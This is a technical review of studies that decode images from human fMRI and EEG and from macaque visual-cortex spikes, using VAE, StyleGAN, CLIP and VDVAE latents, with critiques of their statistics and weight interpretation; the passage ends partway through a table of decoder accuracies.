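Soulos and Isik (2024) ran the first test in people, in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*. They used a disentangled VAE with 24 latents to reanalyse VanRullen and Reddy's fMRI recordings from four people. They agreed on labels for 16 of the latents, such as smile, skin tone or 3D rotation. They then fitted a linear encoding model from the latents to each voxel and compared it with the same model based on an ordinary VAE.

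In the two main face areas at the back and underside of the brain, the disentangled and ordinary VAEs predicted fMRI responses about equally well. This would be expected if the two networks had learned roughly the same space in different bases. Their latents support this explanation, with a correlation of 0.92 after the best linear re-mixing of both. The corresponding correlation for the ordinary face-recognition network was only 0.52, and that network predicted both areas less well. The fMRI scores therefore favour the space that the two VAEs share, but do not show which basis the brain uses.

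The disentangled version's latents were easier to interpret, so Soulos and Isik could test which labelled features predicted activity in which areas. They found that lighting and image tone mattered more in the area further back, while smile and skin tone predicted activity in the one further forward. Some of the eight latents without a clear label also predicted activity in the forward area. Because a voxel pools a very large number of neurons, even a clean match between a latent and a voxel would not show that single neurons encode the feature.

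Other researchers have tested directly whether a network's axes are arbitrary by rotating them. If they are, the network's own axes should match a brain's axes no better than randomly rotated ones do. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes a recent result by Khosla and colleagues that the native axes of vision and hearing networks and of sensory cortex line up with each other more closely than rotated versions do. This supports the general idea behind the β-VAE study, using a better control and networks that were not trained to be disentangled. The same paper reports that the native axes of language models carry some information, but that some other rotation would match better.

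*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the demands of the task can be enough to lead brains and networks to the same axes. Its main example is the neurons in V1 that respond to stripes of a particular width and angle. Units with similar tuning appear in the early layers of networks trained only on some downstream task, not to detect stripes.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) give exact conditions under which an idealised classifier recovers the latent variables that matter for its labels. If it has at least as many units as there are such variables, the best solution recovers them up to a linear re-mixing, which would leave single units uninterpretable. Getting one variable per unit takes several further assumptions, mainly that activity can't go below zero, that it uses energy, that the underlying variables are non-negative and tend to be sparse, and that there are exactly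 as many units as variables. Spikes fit the first two well. An exact match between units and variables is hard to believe of cortex, where Higgins and colleagues found considerable redundancy among just 159 neurons.

Zhou and Klindt's theory also makes a prediction that isn't specific to faces. If some neurons each encode a single variable, the most interpretable neurons in one animal should have the closest counterparts in another. They tested this using responses to 3,200 natural images from 110 IT neurons in one macaque and 58 in another. The correlation between a neuron's interpretability and the quality of its best match in the other animal was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.10) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.31). Both correlations were positive, as predicted, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The correlation was also positive for all twelve ordered pairs of the vision networks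 they tested. IT may well have a shared basis for objects in general, but 168 neurons were too few to show it.

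## GAN and CLIP latents compared on recordings from one monkey

In Brain2GAN, Dado and colleagues extended Chang and Tsao's use of stimuli with known latents to a much wider range of pictures. They used a GAN called StyleGAN to generate the faces and natural images that the monkey saw. *Hyperrealistic neural decoding for reconstructing faces from fMRI activations* had already used an older GAN in the same way for people looking at faces. The team also compared several latent spaces at 960 recording sites along the monkey's ventral stream.

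The monkey had 15 arrays of 64 electrodes: seven arrays in V1, four in V4 and four in IT. It looked at a red dot while four images appeared one after another, each for 200 ms. For each image, the team averaged the multi-unit activity at each electrode over a 100 ms window, which gave 960 values. In V1, the window started 25 ms after the image appeared. It started after 50 ms in V4 and 75 ms in IT.

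The monkey saw 4,000 training faces and 4,000 natural training images, once each. StyleGAN3, trained on face photographs, generated the faces. StyleGAN-XL, a larger version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generated the natural images. The natural images covered 200 categories, with 20 training images and one test image per category. The monkey saw the test images, 100 faces and 200 natural images, 20 times each. The team generated each natural test image from the average latent of its category, so it showed a kind of typical member.

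### StyleGAN's two latents

StyleGAN starts from the z-latent, a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A small network converts z into a second list, the w-latent, which controls the layers that generate the image. For faces, both lists have 512 numbers. For natural images, z has 128, of which half are random and half encode the category.

The conversion helps because z has to follow a fixed distribution, a round cloud of points. In the training photographs, older people wear glasses more often than young people. The generator has to give each kind of face a share of the cloud that matches how common it is, so young people with glasses get a small, squeezed region, and moving in a straight line through z can change age and glasses together. Researchers call such a space entangled. The w-latents have no fixed distribution, so the conversion network can leave some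 regions nearly empty and let age and glasses vary along separate directions.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, measures this with the perceptual path length. One divides the path between two latents into short steps, generates an image at each step and adds up the visual differences between successive images. The total was substantially smaller in w than in z, which suggests that the picture changes more directly along a path through w. But w is still partly entangled. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2021), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, found that the settings for each channel of StyleGAN2's generator are significantly more disentangled than w.

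### Which latents predict the neurons best

For each recording site, Dado and colleagues fitted separate ridge regressions to predict the site's activity from z, w and CLIP latents. They also fitted encoding models using early, middle and late layers of VGG16, a classifier trained to recognise faces for one image set and objects for the other. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on the test images.

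The w-latents beat z and CLIP on both image sets, with extremely small p-values, down to 10⁻²⁹⁷. These p-values mostly reflect the number of sites. They come from t-tests that treat the 960 sites as independent, although the sites all belong to one animal and neighbouring electrodes tend to pick up similar activity. Multiplying each t-value by √(2/960) turns it into a more useful number, the gap between two average scores in units of the spread across sites:

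| Compared with w | Faces | Natural images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z | w ahead by 0.63 | w ahead by 2.03 |
| CLIP | w ahead by 0.73 | w ahead by 0.29 |
| VGG16, early layer | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| VGG16, middle layer | w behind by 0.76 | w behind by 0.58 |
| VGG16, late layer | w behind by 0.69 | w behind by 0.17 |

The largest gap, between w and z on natural images, is probably inflated. The team chose the test images by their w-latents, so it had to search for z-latents that would produce roughly the same w. The z model was therefore trained on randomly drawn latents but tested on latents found by optimisation. The faces give a fairer comparison, and there w had a solid but much smaller lead.

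The paper's text also ranks CLIP slightly above z for faces (p = 0.035), but its statistics suggest the reverse. The t-value has the opposite sign to the one for natural images, where CLIP was clearly ahead, and w led CLIP by more than it led z. The lead of w holds either way, and w also led for faces in a second monkey with 1,024 electrodes. That monkey had no electrodes in IT, so the IT results come from one animal.

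Dado and colleagues conclude that feature disentanglement plays an important role in high-level neural representations, but their regressions support a narrower claim. Rotating the w-latents would leave the ridge predictions unchanged, so w's advantage cannot come from having one visual property per dimension. It must come from the conversion network's nonlinear transformation of z, which no linear map can reproduce. Testing individual dimensions requires a score that changes under rotation, like the one Higgins and colleagues used for the β-VAE.

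The classifier results also fit poorly with a second argument in the paper, that GANs are a more biologically plausible model of vision because they learn without labels. The face generator learns without labels, but it predicted the neurons less well than the middle and late layers of a network trained to name faces. StyleGAN-XL takes the category as an input and is trained with help from a pretrained classifier, so its success on natural images is poor evidence for unsupervised learning. The team replies that generators and classifiers have different objectives, so the scores do not settle which way of learning is more like the brain's. That's fair, but the same reasoning applies equally to w's lead over CLIP.

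### From V1 to IT

For natural images, the average correlation for w rose along the ventral stream, from 0.40 in V1 to 0.47 in V4 and 0.56 in IT. For faces it was flat, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.53. These correlations are not corrected for how noisy the sites in each area are, so small differences between areas mean little.

The rise for natural images fits the idea that w describes the content of a whole picture better than it describes local detail. A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the image. In natural images almost anything can appear in that patch, so a weighted sum of w-latents is unlikely to predict it. Face photographs have the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place, so the latents predict the patch much better, which may be why V1 did as well as IT for faces. Category could also explain part of the rise. Each natural test image came from a different category, and each test latent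 was a category average, so a site that responds to category would be easy to predict.

The team also tested where w belongs in the visual hierarchy. They first assigned each site to whichever of the three VGG16 layers predicted it best. Early layers best predicted most V1 sites and late layers most IT sites, which is the usual pattern. They then replaced one layer at a time with w. For both image sets, most of the sites that w predicted best were in IT. Each comparison set w against only two VGG16 layers, so the layer it replaced might predict those sites even better.

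### Stimuli that suit one of the competitors

Using generated images favoured w over CLIP. The generator produces each image from w, so w contains almost everything that differs between the images. CLIP computes its latent from the finished image and mostly keeps information that would matter for a caption. Captions for 4,000 portraits would be very similar. Consistent with this, w's advantage over CLIP was larger for faces than for natural images.

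This advantage can't be the whole explanation. The z-latents also determine the face completely, yet they did worse than w, so the form of the information matters as well as the amount. VGG16, like CLIP, had to analyse the finished picture, and it still often beat w. The experiment can't show how the neurons respond to anything StyleGAN can't generate.

Using real photographs would remove the bias towards w but introduce one against it, because estimating w from a photograph loses information. Radboud University's *Mind Reading*, a news item about Dado's fMRI research, quotes her as "fairly confident" that a photograph of her mother, which has no known latent, would also give a close reconstruction. Later decoders for natural images use other methods. Le, Papale and colleagues (2024), in *MonkeySee*, reconstructed such images directly from macaque activity with a convolutional network. *Inverse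 receptive field attention for naturalistic image reconstruction from the brain* (2025) trained a decoder with learned attention maps on about 22,000 images shown to a macaque with 960 electrodes. These decoders do not establish which latent space would suit photographs best.

### Decoding the images

For decoding, Dado and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear regression, without a ridge penalty, from the 960 sites to the w-latents and fed the predicted latents into StyleGAN. The reconstructed faces often match the originals in pose, hair, lighting, age and glasses, and the reconstructed natural images often match theirs in shape, colour and object type. Reconstructions from the z-latents were worse.

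The choice of test images may partly explain why latent scores were higher for natural images than for faces (0.80 against 0.55) while picture scores were higher for faces. The natural test latents were averaged over a category, and the face latents were not. Suppose a latent is the sum of three orthogonal parts: one common to all images (length 1), one for the category (length 0.5) and one for the individual image (length 1). A decoder that always returns the common part, whatever the neural activity, has a cosine similarity of 1/1.5 = 0.67 with this latent. Averaging over the category removes the individual part and raises the same decoder's score to 1/1.12 = 0.89. The natural-image and face scores therefore need different baselines.

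Even this useless decoder can easily beat the team's baseline of random latents. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the comparison, using what it calls a permutation test, but the supplement plots 100 rounds. If those were all the rounds, counting wins can't give a p-value below about 0.01. A stricter test would pair each prediction with the wrong test image. A decoder that had learned something about individual images would score worse after this shuffle, while the useless decoder would score exactly the same. Anyone can now run this test on the faces, because Dado, Papale and colleagues (2025) released the latents and neural responses in *Faces dataset (StyleGAN3)*.

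For natural images, the decoder might only be recognising the category. Each test image was the typical member of a category with 20 training images, so a decoder that identified the category and returned its average latent would produce a nearly perfect picture. In the first of two checks, the team left individual training images out of the fit and reconstructed those instead of the category averages. They judged from the pictures that the averages did not explain their results.

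The second was a leave-one-class-out analysis, in which Dado and colleagues removed all the training images of a category before fitting the decoder and then reconstructed that category's test image. They report that this confirmed that their approach goes beyond classification. Holding out categories is the right kind of test, and it is just as important for judging fMRI decoders, but removing one category out of 200 is a mild version. The categories include several breeds of dog, so a decoder trained without Labradors can still produce something close by treating a Labrador as a golden retriever. Removing all the dogs would be a much better test of whether the decoder can build an unfamiliar kind of object from its visual properties.

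### Comparing areas by silencing the others

To compare brain areas, the team kept the decoder fitted to all 960 sites and silenced two areas at a time by replacing their responses with averages. The table gives cosine similarities for the pictures' early and late VGG16 features and for the latents.

| Areas left active | Faces, early | Faces, late | Faces, latent | Natural, early | Natural, late | Natural, latent |
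| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| V1 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| V4 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| IT | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

For faces, IT gave the best reconstructions on most measures, although V1 matched it on the late features. For natural images, V1 was best for early features and IT for late ones, as expected from the visual hierarchy. Several of the differences are small. The table has no baseline row with all three areas silenced, where the decoder would return roughly the average latent, so it is hard to tell how much of a score such as V1's 0.73 comes from V1.

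The area with the highest similarity doesn't necessarily contain the most information, though Dado and colleagues say it is reasonable to conclude that it does. A regression divides its weights among inputs that carry overlapping information. Suppose an IT site encodes a latent perfectly, while a V1 site encodes the same latent plus noise with a quarter of the latent's variance. The best decoder gives the V1 site a weight of zero. With IT silenced, the decoder's output carries no information about the latent, so V1 appears to contain none. But a decoder fitted to the V1 site alone would predict the latent with a correlation of 0.89.

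The silencing method therefore measures how much the fitted decoder relies on an area. The team chose it for that purpose and mentions that a separate decoder could instead be fitted to each area. Separate decoders would better compare the information in each area, but only at the recorded sites. V1 had more electrodes than IT (448 versus 256), but each V1 neuron responds to such a small part of the image that those electrodes can easily miss most of it.

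The team also decoded activity over time, using 100 ms windows that advanced in 25 ms steps. Before the image appeared, the reconstructions looked like an average face or object, and distinctive features then emerged gradually. Scores for V1 rose slightly earlier than those for V4 and IT. For natural images, V1 stayed ahead on low-level features, while V4 and IT rose together and overtook it on high-level ones. Neighbouring windows share three quarters of their data, so the method can show the order of events but not precise delays. The average-looking reconstructions at the start are also partly a product of the analysis, because each test response is averaged over 20 showings with different images before them, which would cancel out any trace of the previous image.

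### Linearity stacking

StyleGAN's latents allow a kind of arithmetic. The average of the latents for a neutral face and a smiling face gives a face with a slight smile. Dado and colleagues point out that one can do the same arithmetic on the neural responses, because the decoder is linear too. They call this linearity stacking. If the decoder is $\hat y(x) = W^\top x + b$, then for any two responses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any number $\alpha$,

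$$\hat y\big(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2\big) = \alpha\,\hat y(x_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y(x_2) .$$

For example, suppose the decoder has weights 2 and 1 for two neurons and a constant of 4. The responses (3, 1) and (1, 3) decode to 11 and 9, which average to 10. The average response, (2, 2), also decodes to 10. Averaging before or after decoding therefore gives the same latent and the same picture. Averaging the pictures generated from 11 and 9 pixel by pixel would give a different image, usually a double exposure, because the generator is not linear.

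The equation holds for every linear decoder, including one fitted to shuffled data, so the smooth series of pictures in the paper is not evidence that the brain represents faces linearly. The decoder turns the average of two responses into a halfway face even if the monkey's neurons would respond differently to that face. If the neurons in the example responded to the halfway face with (2, 3), the decoder would return 11 instead of 10.

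Testing this would require generating the halfway face, showing it to the monkey and comparing the real response with the average of the responses to the other two faces. Chang and Tsao did a similar experiment with newly made faces. The smile may be a hard case, since Radboud University quotes Dado as saying that smiles are very difficult to decode from fMRI, while pose is easy.

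## Spikes from three monkeys mapped into CLIP and VDVAE embeddings

CLIP and VDVAE can compute a vector for any image, whereas a photograph has no known StyleGAN latent. In *Monkey Perceptogram*, Fei and colleagues use both models to decode ordinary photographs from the spikes of three macaques. Because every map they fit is linear, they can also filter the spikes through a latent space and draw a picture of what each electrode seems to prefer. Fei, Ravishankar and colleagues first tried this approach in *Perceptogram* (2024) on human EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp.

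### Two sets of recordings

All three monkeys looked at photographs of objects from the THINGS collection. The TVSD recordings come from monkeys F and N, and Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe them in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax*. Ryusuke Hayashi and Hoko Nakada recorded the THINGS macaque IT Dataset (TITD) from the third monkey, BM160, whose four electrode arrays all lie in IT, in a row from back to front.

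| | BM160 (TITD) | Monkey F (TVSD) | Monkey N (TVSD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrodes in V1, V4, IT | 0, 0, 512 | 512, 192, 320 | 448, 256, 256 |
| Training images | 8,640 | 22,248 | 22,248 |
| Showings of each | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Test images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Showings of each | 48 | 30 | 30 |
| Image, then blank | 300 ms, 300 ms | 200 ms, 200 ms | 200 ms, 200 ms |

The TVSD abstract's figure of more than 25,000 images probably includes repeated showings of the test images, since 22,248 training images plus 100 test images shown 30 times each comes to 25,248.

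### Four kinds of picture from the same spikes

Fei and colleagues fit a separate ridge map from the standardised spike counts to each target. They produce the main pictures with unCLIP, which combines the rescaled CLIP and VAE predictions. They make a second set by predicting VDVAE latents and decoding them with VDVAE's own decoder. The last two targets are PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which images vary as independently as possible. Both are linear in the pixels, so inverting the transform gives the picture.

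Pictures from CLIP tend to show the right category, such as an animal when the original was an animal, and also keep a strong colour cast, a round shape or a busy texture. unCLIP also receives the VAE latent, so the colour and shape may not come from the CLIP embedding. VDVAE pictures lose the category but emphasise texture and colour. PCA pictures mostly show overall brightness, and ICA pictures show saturated colour and contrast.

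The spikes are the same in all four cases, so a feature that is missing from a picture may still be present in the neurons. For example, a PCA picture that shows only light and dark patches doesn't mean BM160's IT neurons respond only to brightness. A feature appears in a picture if the spikes carry it in linear form and the target keeps it, or if the generator adds it. Comparing targets helps with the first two conditions, but not with identifying what the generator added.

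The monkey paper does not report its ridge penalties. Fei and colleagues list the penalties for their EEG maps, and the best value for predicting CLIP was zero. They needed no penalty because they had 16,540 training images for 1,360 inputs. BM160, by contrast, has more inputs than training images, so its map depends heavily on the unreported penalty. The monkey paper also describes normalising the spikes over 16,540 training classes, a number that belongs to the EEG data and was presumably left over from the earlier text.

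The paper also miscites earlier work. It credits MonkeySee, by Le and colleagues, with the first published reconstructions from TVSD, but cites *Monkey See, Model Knew*, a different 2024 paper, about language models that predict visual brain activity.

### Eight scores, three monkeys and a scalp

Fei and colleagues score the pictures with eight measures previously used for Brain-Diffuser, a decoder for human fMRI. The first two compare the reconstruction directly with the photograph. The next four are pairwise identification scores based on network features of both pictures. The last two are distances between network features, so lower is better. The monkey scores are presumably for the unCLIP pictures. The last column gives the average for ten people in the EEG study, also with unCLIP.

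| Score | What it compares | BM160 | F | N | Human EEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixCorr | Pixel values, by correlation | 0.251 | 0.214 | 0.218 | 0.223 |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure | 0.390 | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.370 |
| AlexNet(2) | Early features of a classifier | 0.891 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.875 |
| AlexNet(5) | Later features of the same classifier | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.915 |
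| Inception | Output features of a second classifier | 0.813 | 0.722 | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| CLIP | CLIP embeddings | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.806 |
| EffNet (lower is better) | Output features of a third classifier | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| SwAV (lower is better) | Output features of a network trained without labels | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.538 | 0.530 |

A CLIP score of 0.81 to 0.82 means that a reconstruction resembled its own photograph more than another test photograph in about four out of five comparisons. The differences between the monkeys on this score are too small to interpret. *A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data* reports a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 across individual images for the same measure. If the scores here vary by about as much, the standard error with 100 test images is about 0.02.

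BM160 has the best result on six of the eight scores, although it has no electrodes in V1 or V4. Its lead of about 0.08 on Inception is probably too large to be chance. These results don't establish that IT alone is enough or that the earlier areas add nothing.

But the monkeys differ in too many other ways. BM160 saw each training image four times, which halves the noise in the average response if the noise is independent. It also saw each test image more often, saw each picture for longer, and had far more electrodes in IT than either of the other monkeys. The TVSD monkeys had the advantage of more than twice as many different training images. The paper doesn't say whether the two sets of test photographs are the same, so one set may be easier.

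Comparing areas within the same animals avoids most of these problems. The modular pipeline study made this comparison in monkeys F and N, using a nonlinear decoder that predicts CLIP embeddings. The right image ranked first out of 100 in 67.5% of cases with IT electrodes alone, 33.1% with V4 and 24.4% with V1. Using all areas together raised this only to 69.3%, so at these electrodes, IT carries nearly all the information this decoder could use to predict a CLIP embedding. V1 and V4 might contribute more if the target kept more visual detail. Fei and colleagues report that the VDVAE pictures from F and N show more detail than BM160's, but they judged this by eye and give no scores.

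The EEG column is more surprising. Seventeen electrodes on the back of the scalp, each picking up the summed activity of a huge number of neurons, did about as well as a thousand electrodes inside the cortex of monkeys F and N. Pairwise identification is a lenient test, but that can't fully explain the result, because EEG also compares well in retrieval. A linear regression from EEG to CLIP ranked the right image first out of 200 in 25% of cases, while Ciferri and colleagues' linear map from TVSD spikes, also fitted by squared error, ranked it first in 21.4% of cases with only 100 candidates.

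The people in the EEG study saw each training image four times and each test image 80 times, and averaging over these repeats probably explains much of the study's success. The photographs and the details of the fits also differed between studies. I would not treat any of these scores as a measure of how much visual information a recording contains.

Four of the scores also have no obvious chance level, so it is unclear what pixel correlation a decoder would get if it ignored the spikes and always drew a typical photograph. For EEG, Fei and colleagues estimated chance by decoding the 200 ms before the image appeared, but the monkey paper has no such baseline. Fei and colleagues also warn that SSIM suits slightly distorted pictures and seems unreliable for reconstructions this far from the original. SSIM hardly improved when they gave the decoder more than 50 ms of EEG, while the other scores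 kept improving up to 400 ms. In the monkey data, BM160 ranks last by SSIM but first by pixel correlation.

They propose that linear maps work because the brain and CLIP group images in similar ways. To test this, they computed the similarity between every pair of test images, once from the EEG and once from CLIP. The two sets had an average correlation of 0.22. People with a higher correlation also tended to have better reconstructions (r = 0.58), but with only ten people, a relationship at least this strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Both EEG and CLIP separate animals from food, and a few coarse groups like these could produce much of the 0.22. The results are some evidence that the brain and CLIP group images similarly, mostly at the level of broad categories.

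### Filtering spikes through a latent space

Fei and colleagues apply a decoder to the test responses and then an encoding model to the decoded latents, which leads back to spikes. If $W_d$ holds the decoder's weights and $W_e$ the encoding model's, the filtered response is

$$\tilde x = W_e^\top W_d^\top x .$$

The filtered response has the same format as the original, with one number for each electrode and time bin, but keeps only activity related to the latent. In the EEG paper, Fei and colleagues prove that every filtered response is a combination of the columns of $X^\top Y$, which describes how each neural input covaries with each latent dimension across the training images. If an electrode's activity in some time bin has zero covariance with every latent dimension, its filtered value for that bin is therefore zero, however strong the activity is.

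The proof shows which patterns can pass through the filter, but not how strongly. In real data, chance correlations are never exactly zero, so even a filter fitted to shuffled latents would let some activity through. Such a filter would be a good control, particularly for BM160, where the large number of inputs makes overfitting easy.

To make a map for a type of image, Fei and colleagues average the filtered responses to all test images of that type. They grouped the images into animals, food and other things by clustering their CLIP embeddings. For texture, they filtered the spikes through VDVAE instead and sorted the images by how much fine detail they contain. In BM160, the maps looked like this:

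| Images | First clear activity | Where in IT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 125–150 ms | One end of the most anterior array |
| Food | 75–100 ms | Scattered over the two middle arrays |
| Textured | 75–100 ms | Mostly the two middle arrays |
| Smooth | 75–100 ms | The two middle arrays, and slightly into the most posterior one |

Fei and colleagues read the early, scattered food pattern as a sign that food is visually varied. But the pattern may have little to do with food, since the pattern for textured images appears at the same time and in the same arrays. They caution in the EEG paper that food in these photographs tends to be highly textured and warm in colour, while animals often stand in front of green or bluish backgrounds. Neurons that respond to texture would then respond to food too. For the EEG maps of categories, they reduced the colour problem by turning the images grey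 before computing their CLIP embeddings. They mention no such step in the monkey paper, and removing colour would still leave the texture.

The animal pattern is easier to believe because it differs from the texture patterns in both time and place, but it comes from one monkey, and the paper gives no statistical test of the difference in onset. In the human EEG maps, the difference between smooth and textured images also appears first, from about 100 ms, followed by the animal signal from about 180 ms.

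The decoder combines all the time bins to estimate one latent, and the encoding model then predicts every bin from that latent. The filtered value at 125 ms for a particular photograph is thus a prediction based on the whole response. The onset marks the earliest bin in which the latent could predict the spikes across the training images.

Fei and colleagues tested timing more directly in EEG. They took the responses to two images, swapped a 120 ms stretch between them, and decoded the result. With a gopher and a gorilla, the fur changed shade when the swapped window was centred between 100 and about 260 ms. With a cat and a sausage, the cat began to look like food for windows centred between 240 and 280 ms, and the sausage began to look like an animal for those between 200 and 360 ms. The swaps show which parts of the response the decoder relies on, and category again appears later than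 shade. These results come from only two pairs of images, but the same test could also be run on spikes.

### Pictures of what an electrode prefers

Fei and colleagues arrange the pictures that unCLIP draws from the encoding weights by time bin and by the electrodes' positions.

In BM160, the pictures at 75–100 ms show simple shapes, patches of colour and edges. They form three clusters in the three more posterior arrays. At around 125 ms these clusters grow, and a few faces appear at the very front of the most anterior array. By 150 ms the faces form a larger cluster, which remains for the rest of the map. In monkey F, shapes and textures appear first in V1, at 40–80 ms. Colour is strongest in V1 and V4 at about 120 ms, and some IT electrodes produce face-like pictures from 160–200 ms onwards.

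They also sorted all the weight vectors by cosine similarity and coloured the electrodes accordingly. BM160's electrodes formed three groups, one at the front of IT, one in the two middle arrays and one at the back, and the front group matched the area with the faces. This analysis is better evidence than the pictures because it involves no generator. However, neighbouring electrodes can share noise, which produces similar errors in their weights and would make the groups look tidier than they are. One could check this by fitting the weights separately on two halves of the training images and comparing each electrode's weights from one half with its neighbours' weights from the other.

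### Which weights to interpret

Plotting encoding weights was a better choice than plotting decoder weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate the difference with two channels recorded under two conditions. The first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. The second has the same average in both, but its noise tends to go down when the first channel's noise goes up. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first to cancel noise, which raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

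Haufe and colleagues call such weights an extraction filter. The activation pattern, by contrast, describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. One can convert a filter into a pattern by

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1} ,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the recorded data and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ the covariance of the decoder's outputs. In the example this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

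The output's variance is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), and the second channel correctly drops out. The penalty and correlations between sources can still affect the signs of the converted values, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only their size.

In TVSD, Papale and colleagues found that shared fluctuations were strongest between neurons with similar tuning. A decoder therefore has plenty of noise to cancel, and a map of its weights could easily be misleading.

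Encoding weights avoid this problem when the aim is to find which electrodes carry a given feature. The weight pictures, however, use all 1,024 weights of a single electrode and are meant to show which features it prefers. The latent dimensions are the inputs here and the spike count is the output, so the weights act as an extraction filter on the latent dimensions, and correlations between those dimensions distort the weights in the same way.

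Suppose one latent dimension tracks how animal-like a picture is and another tracks how green it is. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because animals often stand on grass. A neuron fires in proportion to the first dimension minus half the second, so its weights are (1, −0.5) and the weight picture would show an animal with as little green as possible. But the neuron's activity has a covariance of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with the animal dimension and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 with the green one, so the photographs that drive it most are, on average, greener than usual.

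The ridge penalty can also change the picture. If it equals the number of training images in this example, the weights become about 0.29 and 0.04. The green weight changes from negative to positive, although the neuron and the photographs are the same. As the penalty increases further, the weights point closer to the direction of the covariances, (0.6, 0.3). Without knowing the penalties, a reader can't tell where the monkey pictures lie between the unpenalized weights and the direction of the covariances.

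The weights give the direction in embedding space that raises the predicted firing rate fastest. The covariances show what the effective photographs have in common, much like the spike-triggered averages that Chang and Tsao computed for faces. Fei and colleagues describe the weight picture as the "ideal stimulus" under the linear model. The weight direction is the best among all vectors of a given length, but it may not be the embedding of any photograph, since most vectors are not.

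### Checking a preferred image

This problem is hard to see because the generator produces a plausible image from almost any vector. In the EEG study, for example, the weights for 160–200 ms at electrodes on the side of the head produced pictures of faces only after Fei and colleagues multiplied the weights by −1. They did this because faces are known to produce a negative voltage there at about 170 ms. Without the sign change, the same weights produced scenes. Both sets of pictures look meaningful, and someone who didn't know the physiology could have come up with an explanation for either.

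The sign of a weight is less ambiguous with spike counts, because a positive weight means more firing. But it is still unclear how often a face would appear by chance. BM160's map begins at 0 ms, before any signal from the image can have reached IT, so the weights in its first bin contain only noise. Someone who didn't know which bin each picture came from could count the faces in that bin and in the later ones. It would also help to leave out electrodes whose responses the encoding model can't predict on new images, because their weights mean little. For F and N, *TVSD* (Papale, Wang and colleagues) provides a reliability value for every electrode, which could serve as a first filter.

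Another check, which also requires no new monkey recordings, is to compute the CLIP embedding of the generated picture, feed it to the encoding model, and see whether the predicted firing rate is higher than for the best real photographs. If it isn't, unCLIP has failed to produce a picture that matches the weights.

These checks still rely on the linear model. To validate a preferred image, an experimenter has to show it to the monkey and record from the same electrode. Williams reports in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons* that two groups did this in 2019 with other synthetic images. Pictures generated from the weights of other electrodes would be a good comparison, because they share the generator's style. The electrode should respond more to its own picture than to those, and preferably more than to the best photographs in the training set. For the face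 cluster in BM160, the comparison should also include animals with their faces hidden, since the animal map and the face pictures both point to the front of IT and may reflect the same neurons.

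## Linear and nonlinear decoders compared on the same spikes

Fei and colleagues fitted only linear maps, so their pictures can't show how much more information a nonlinear decoder would have extracted from the same spikes. Ciferri and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear decoders on the TVSD recordings from monkeys F and N. They trained seven decoders to predict a 512-number CLIP embedding from the first 200 ms of activity after an image appeared, and scored them by retrieval among the 100 test images. They trained each decoder once with each of two losses (the quantities that training tries to minimize).

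### Squared error and the contrastive loss

The first loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the true one. The second is a contrastive loss, which also takes the other images into account. For a batch of images, let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the prediction for image $i$ and the true embedding of image $j$. Image $i$ then contributes

$$\ell_i = \log \sum_j e^{(S_{ij}-S_{ii})/\tau} ,$$

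and the loss is the average of these contributions over the batch. The term for the image itself is always 1, so $\ell_i$ is close to zero when the prediction is much more similar to its own image than to the others. The temperature $\tau$, which the decoder learns during training, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts.

Squared error and the contrastive loss can rank the same predictions in opposite orders. Suppose a batch has two images, all vectors have length 1, and $\tau$ is 0.1. One prediction has a similarity of 0.9 to the right image and 0.85 to the wrong one. Another has similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. The first has the lower squared distance (0.2 against 1.0), but the second has the lower contrastive loss (0.05 against 0.47) because the gap between its similarities is larger.

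### The seven decoders

Four of the decoders apply either a linear map or a network with one hidden layer to each electrode's activity, averaged over the 200 ms either equally or with weights from temporal attention. The fifth applies a linear map to all 200 time points at once. The last two are sequence networks, one recurrent (an LSTM) and one convolutional (a TCN). The table gives retrieval accuracy in percent, averaged over both monkeys and five training runs. Chance is 1% for top-1 and 5% for top-5.

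| Decoder | Top-1, squared error | Top-1, contrastive | Top-5, squared error | Top-5, contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, all time points | 10.1 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 72.6 |
| Linear, time average | 21.4 | 54.9 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Hidden layer, time average | 24.0 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 90.1 |
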